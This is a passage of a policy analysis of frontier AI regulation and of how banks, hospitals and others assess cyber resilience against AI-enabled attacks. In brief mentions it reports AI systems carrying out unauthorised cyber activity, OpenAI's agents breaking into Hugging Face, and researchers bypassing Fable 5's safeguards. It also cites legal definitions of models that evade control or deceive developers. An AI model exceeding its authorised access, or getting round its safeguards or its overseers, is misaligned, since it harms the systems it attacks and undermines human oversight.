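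The Commission sent its first information requests in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Accounts of the requests differ. Borak describes them as covering safety, security and training. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with the responsible commissioner, says that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. It describes a separate set, sent to selected developers of the most advanced models, that asked:

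- how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access they give outside evaluators
- what they do about the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor a model after release.

These questions are closer to a test of preparedness than a review of written policy, because developers have to describe what they actually do. The Commission did not say who received the security requests.

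The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). No fine or finding against a developer had become widely known by early December. Through incident reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic each told EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by their AI systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

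### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

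The law does not specify how likely such an event may be, but it requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on its own reasonable schedule, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A company therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model to itself, as Anthropic has done with Model 2, if the model's training passed the computing threshold.

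The law also limits one argument from marginal risk. Its definition leaves out dangerous information only if people could get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a rival's model gives the same advice. In the earlier example of five companies that each add one percentage point to a novice's chance of success, the fifth company could not use the other four as its baseline.

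Letting companies set their own limits allows the law to cover hazards that legislators did not foresee, and companies can update their limits faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a company can be fined for failing to pause if it promised to pause, and probably not if it only promised to "consider" pausing. This gives companies a reason to write the vague commitments that score badly on SaferAI's scorecard. A company can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February.

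California's reporting rules cover few near misses. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, there must be harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model must have deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without injuring anyone. Unless that activity met the test for deception, California probably had no right to a report. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This excludes much of the best evidence about a hazard with almost no severe cases to learn from.

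The computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the computing power before training, but it covers less over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). A developer could then build an equally dangerous model at a tenth of California's threshold. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year.

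The fines are small. They apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, although a company could commit several violations. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Only the state's attorney general can sue, but the law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a danger.

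No penalty under SB 53 was widely known by early December, though an ongoing investigation might not be public. There is also no official account of what developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing summaries until January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It therefore has no enforcement record yet. The act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also requires developers to write a framework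 and comply with it.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery, so a company might argue that the period had not started while it was still investigating. Neither deadline helps when an incident goes unnoticed.

The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to fund the office. They cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than evidence of safety, so the requirement works more like a register than a licence.

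The office's power to write rules may be more useful than the register, because rules can adapt to a changing hazard faster than legislation and could specify what counts as an adequate description of a threshold. New York already requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe their approach.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version of the act cut the largest fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act does not require anyone outside a company to check the company's claims, though a New York State Senate bill would add third-party verifiers. The act's oversight office does not have to publish its first report until January 2028.

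### OpenAI's policy in legal terms

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how a company adapts its safety policy to these laws. OpenAI designates it as the framework California requires and as the public summary of the framework it gives the AI Office. The company's Preparedness Framework remains in force.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
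|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Compliance with laws in California and the EU |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Hazards | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
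| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models that meet the legal definitions, mainly after release |

The capability levels changed less than the labels. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that OpenAI said Astra might have reached in August. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons keeps the High threshold's comparison with the tools of 2021. OpenAI therefore lowered the death toll that counts by a factor of at least 20 without making its main capability tiers stricter to match. Because these tiers were written to prevent thousands of deaths, they may be set too high to prevent an incident that kills 51 people.

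The translation also leaves gaps. California's threshold of 50 people includes serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's summary of the harm mentions only deaths. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI gives none. It calls its approach exploratory and says that, for much of this risk, monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The confidential version could contain more detail, so the AI Office can judge whether OpenAI meets the Code, but the public cannot.

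The change of document could also affect what a court can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry less legal weight, although OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices. Some of the newer document's language is loose. OpenAI writes that it "may" consult external experts, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which describes past practice but does not clearly commit it to continue. An assessor should check whether each important safeguard in a company's own policy also appears, as a firm commitment, in the document it files for legal purposes.

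### The federal testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*), and would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the benchmark lays the foundation for a mandatory system. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without statutory authority, and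 the order cites none.

Testing measures part of an unknown risk. Officials can use classified information about attackers, and they have no commercial interest in a low score. But a cyber benchmark provides no evidence about biological weapons or automated research, and it can saturate like any other test. Thirty days may also be long enough to find a problem but too short to fix it. The company in the earlier example needed six months to put its safeguards in place.

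### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later.

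Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other released models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The bypass was alarming if officials were comparing Fable 5 with a world without such models, but it added little to the capabilities already available if they were comparing it with rival models then on sale. The government never published which comparison it used.

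The order showed that the government can withdraw a model within hours, faster than the EU's staged process is likely to allow. That speed is valuable if a model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. Harvard Law Review describes export-control law as a strained fit for the purpose. In 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

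Anthropic regained access by agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately, so other developers cannot tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks during the same period.

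The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore have no published standard for judging the government's tests or the companies that take them.

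Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare, because a company that does not know the government's threshold cannot set an alert far enough below it to leave time for better safeguards. De Mooy accepts that some tests must stay classified but argues that the government could still publish the capabilities that trigger a review, as it has long published technical limits for encryption exports. As of August, one bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required independent audits and security testing, and another would have required the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

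## Assessing organisations exposed to AI they did not build

A hospital cannot learn from a developer's risk report whether it would survive an attack that used the developer's model. Banks, water companies and benefits offices have the same problem, because few of them could test a frontier model properly. But each can measure how long it would take to recover from an attack, and decide how long the people who depend on it could cope with the disruption. British financial regulators base their resilience rules on comparing these two times.

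### Impact tolerances

Two regulators apply the rules, which took effect in March 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. The rules require each firm to list its important business services, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it judges tolerable and must include a length of time. Firms had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

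A firm does not have to estimate how likely a disruption is or what might cause it. In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), described the approach as "predicated on the assumption of disruption". This is useful when a firm loses an AI supplier. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, and the model was unavailable for 19 days. A bank that relied on it for fraud checks, with a tolerance of one day, would have needed a substitute for the other 18. It could have identified that need in advance without foreseeing the order.

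Likelihood matters again when the firm tests itself, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. Bailey wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for these scenarios by making attacks faster, larger and more complex, but did not say by how much. The firm also sets its own tolerance, and can pass easily if it sets a generous one. An assessor should ask what harm customers would suffer in the last hour before the tolerance is reached.

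A limit on duration alone can miss large differences in harm, because a three-hour failure does much less damage on a quiet Sunday than on the day most employers pay wages. In October 2025 the regulators observed that the most mature firms also considered the value and volume of the business affected, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

### A payment service that recovers too slowly

If a bank estimates that its customers could manage without payments for 16 hours, it should base that estimate on the customers with the fewest alternatives. Britain's AI minister has encouraged people to hold two bank accounts in case of cyberattacks, but Global News' *Open 2 bank accounts in case of cyberattack and AI disruptions* cites research that only 37% of people aged 55 to 64 have more than one.

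In a drill, staff take two hours to isolate the affected systems, five to find a clean backup, seven to rebuild the servers and four to check customers' balances. Payments restart after 18 hours, two hours too late.

By then 18 hours' worth of payments are waiting. If the system can process twice the normal volume, half its capacity handles new payments and the other half clears the backlog in another 18 hours. The bank has two ways to shorten the disruption.

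| Change | Payments restart after | Backlog cleared after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 hours | 36 hours |
| Capacity for three times the normal volume | 18 hours | 27 hours |
| Clean servers kept ready, so rebuilding takes 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Both | 12 hours | 18 hours |

With clean servers, the bank meets its tolerance if recovery time is measured until payments restart, but not if it is measured until the backlog is cleared. The bank should choose between these definitions before the drill. It could also build a basic stand-in service that handles wages and other urgent payments first. Bailey mentioned that regulators might expect such a facility for the most critical services.

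Recovering quickly is not always the right aim, because a bank that restarts with corrupted records could send money to the wrong people. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its tolerance for payments after a 2022 test in which firms modelled corrupted payment data.

The method works outside finance too. A hospital could set a tolerance for delays to blood test results, and a water company could set one for losing remote control of its pumps. Organisations' tolerances also depend on each other. A bank that can recover its own systems in 12 hours will still be offline after that if its telephone network needs three days to recover.

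### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It prescribes more of the testing than the British rules do.

| | UK rules | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Harm from losing a service | Systems that support critical functions |
| Limit on disruption | Impact tolerance for each important service | Recovery time objective for each function |
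| Regular testing | Severe but plausible scenarios, with the method largely left to the firm | Tests of all systems supporting critical functions at least once a year, except at the smallest firms |
| Simulated attacks | CBEST, a Bank of England scheme for important firms | Threat-led penetration tests at least every three years for firms that supervisors select |

In a threat-led penetration test, specialists imitate the methods of real attackers against a firm's live systems, usually without warning the staff who defend them. The results are strong evidence of how well the firm detects intruders, which a paper scenario can't provide. Technology suppliers that support the firm's critical functions must cooperate with the test.

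Models can improve a lot in the three years between such tests. If the length of cyber tasks they can complete kept doubling about every five months, roughly the pace AISI had measured by February, they would complete tasks about 150 times as long by the next test (2^(36/5) ≈ 147). Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, but testers copy known attackers, so they may still miss methods that only newer models make practical. An impact tolerance does not go out of date in this way, because it depends on what customers can bear.

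### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 assess

Organisations often point to two other documents as evidence that they manage AI well. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide with four functions: governing AI by assigning responsibility for it, mapping where the organisation uses it and what could go wrong, measuring the risks, and managing them. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept and does not issue certificates.

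ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI management system that includes policies, risk assessments, assessments of how its AI affects people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, usually for three years with yearly checks.

Both documents concern AI that an organisation develops, supplies or uses. A hospital could hold a certificate for the software that reads its scans and still lose its patient records to criminals with an AI model the hospital has never used. The auditors would have no reason to check whether it could restore the records. Cybersecurity standards, such as the Cyber Assessment Framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), are more relevant to that attack. The framework assesses whether an organisation achieves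 outcomes such as detecting intruders and recovering essential services.

Even for the AI it covers, a certificate is weak evidence about severe events. The organisation chooses the scope, and auditors check only a sample of records. If they found no faults in 20 incident records, the fault rate could still be as high as about 14%. Those records come from ordinary incidents, so they may not show how staff would cope with a disaster. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no maximum recovery time. A certificate is better evidence that somebody is responsible for the organisation's AI and that managers review problems, since many organisations lack these arrangements.

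Public bodies face an extra difficulty, because citizens usually cannot switch to another provider. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies rank each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse an error, and agree in advance what would trigger stricter controls or suspension. Xavier also argues that they cannot pass responsibility to their suppliers. The proposal synthesises other work, and Xavier has not tested it. A benefits office that suspends its AI needs enough staff to process claims by hand, so it should practise doing so.

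### What British supervisors did in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws at scale, appeared in April. The Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Some of this work looked at whether AI trading agents would all sell at once in a crisis, which is a different hazard from cyberattack.

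The supervisors' later actions dealt more directly with attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Action | New duty for firms? |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Bank began a stress test based on the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | No, firms take part voluntarily |
| 15 May | The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms how to prepare for frontier AI attacks | No new expectations |
| 19 November | The FCA, PRA and Bank proposed detailed guidance on cyber resilience | No new rules |
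| 26 November | The Bank announced that its 2027 stress test would include frontier AI threats | Probably voluntary, as before |

In the May statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury wrote that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They asked boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers and consider automated defences.

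The November guidance would use the NCSC's framework as a benchmark for supervision. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* reports that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that attackers may have reached. This would make the invented bank's drill much harder, because its staff assumed that a clean backup existed. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027.

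Supervisors could respond without new rules because the existing rules did not specify the cause of a disruption. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) notes that the regulators still expect the guidance to prompt firms to find and fix gaps, and that the PRA plans to give cyber resilience much greater weight in its supervision. But firms need only meet a recovery standard that, as Bailey acknowledges in his letter, may no longer be high enough. He says the Bank is considering whether to expect more.

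The hazard is developing faster than the stress tests can produce findings. In summer 2027, the Bank will publish findings from the test it began in April. On the same timetable, findings from the test that includes frontier AI would be published in summer 2028. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the authorities are preparing an exercise on coordinating their response to simultaneous cyber incidents.

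Simultaneous incidents matter because firms share suppliers. If ten banks each plan to switch to the same reserve provider, which has room for three, each would pass a separate drill, but seven would fail if all ten had to switch at once. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets regulators supervise important suppliers directly once the Treasury has designated them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026) reported that the Treasury Committee had criticised the government for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year. In July, Bailey expected the first designations within days.

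Bailey reported that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had proposed twelve practices for managing AI risk, including one on cyber risk that draws on lessons from frontier AI. A group of cyber experts from the G7 countries was also expanding its work on AI.

### Findings on firms' readiness

The public knows little about how ready individual firms are. Bailey declined to publish supervisors' findings because they are confidential, and gave no figure for how many firms would meet their tolerances in a severe attack. Confidentiality is reasonable because a list of badly defended banks would help attackers, but supervisors could still publish the share of firms that exceeded their tolerance in a test.

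The Bank's 2025 review of its CBEST tests found that insufficient detection was a common weakness, according to ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. A firm that detects an intruder late has less time left to recover. A main finding of the Bank's 2024 stress test was that firms need to better understand their role in financial stability and what happens when they disconnect from one another. Banks may protect themselves by cutting off an infected competitor, which spreads the disruption to its customers' payments.

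Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years. Attacks were increasing and firms may have become better at noticing them, so the high total does not show that their defences had worsened.

### The case that ordinary controls are enough

The NCSC provided the best evidence for this view in November. It had recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which disrupted services, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of flaw. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes automated tools that search for systems open to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. The NCSC stressed that AI does not make established security measures obsolete, and that basic practices matter even more now that attackers can find weak points faster.

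The NCSC's annual review supports the same conclusion. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, deceptive emails, misused accounts and remote access services. An organisation that neglects to secure these routes gains little from a sophisticated plan for frontier AI.

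Some controls work however many times an attacker tries. A machine with no connection to the internet has no login page for an automated tool to find, and an account that needs a physical security key cannot be opened with a guessed password alone. Other controls only make each attempt unlikely to succeed. If staff overlook one malicious email in 1,000, an attacker who sends ten has about a 1% chance of getting at least one past them, but an attacker who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Because cheap automation lets attackers try many more times, an assessor should ask which of an organisation's defences depend on attackers giving up.

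### The case that speed changes the answer

A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes faster and more capable attacks than the NCSC does. According to the law firm, frontier models help attackers turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours, while many firms take longer to install the fix. The NCSC said the attackers it had seen were not even exploiting known, unpatched flaws. Both accounts could be accurate if the law firm's clients are mostly large financial firms that have already dealt with weak passwords. But A&O Shearman sells advice on such incidents and published no figures, so the NCSC's account deserves more weight as a description of typical attacks.

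Patching faster can cause more outages. Suppose a firm installs 1,000 updates a year and one in 500 causes an outage, so it has two outages a year. If AI tools find so many flaws that the firm must install 5,000 updates a year, and hurried testing doubles the failure rate, it will have 20. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee warned that patching could become a source of risk to the whole system, even in its more benign scenarios.

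Defending a system quickly can also interrupt it. A&O Shearman point out that a firm may have to cancel the passwords its own software uses, or take systems offline, before an intruder's agents can exploit them. Either step could push a service past its impact tolerance. An assessor should therefore include this decision in a drill and check that the person on duty knows how much disruption the firm will accept to stop an attack.

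The strongest reason for doubt is that the NCSC's evidence covers about three months of attacks, many of them using cheap open models. Using those months to predict the next few years would assume that the pattern of attacks will stay the same. GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, although nobody was defending the network. Bailey reported expert evidence that such abilities will eventually spread, including through open models with far weaker safeguards. The NCSC had earlier judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade.

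Organisations should still fix ordinary weaknesses first, since attackers are using them now and the fixes will also hinder stronger models. But good controls cannot replace a tested recovery plan. Once a bank has removed its weak passwords, it should repeat its payment drill, assuming that an attacker still got in and reached the backups within the first hour.
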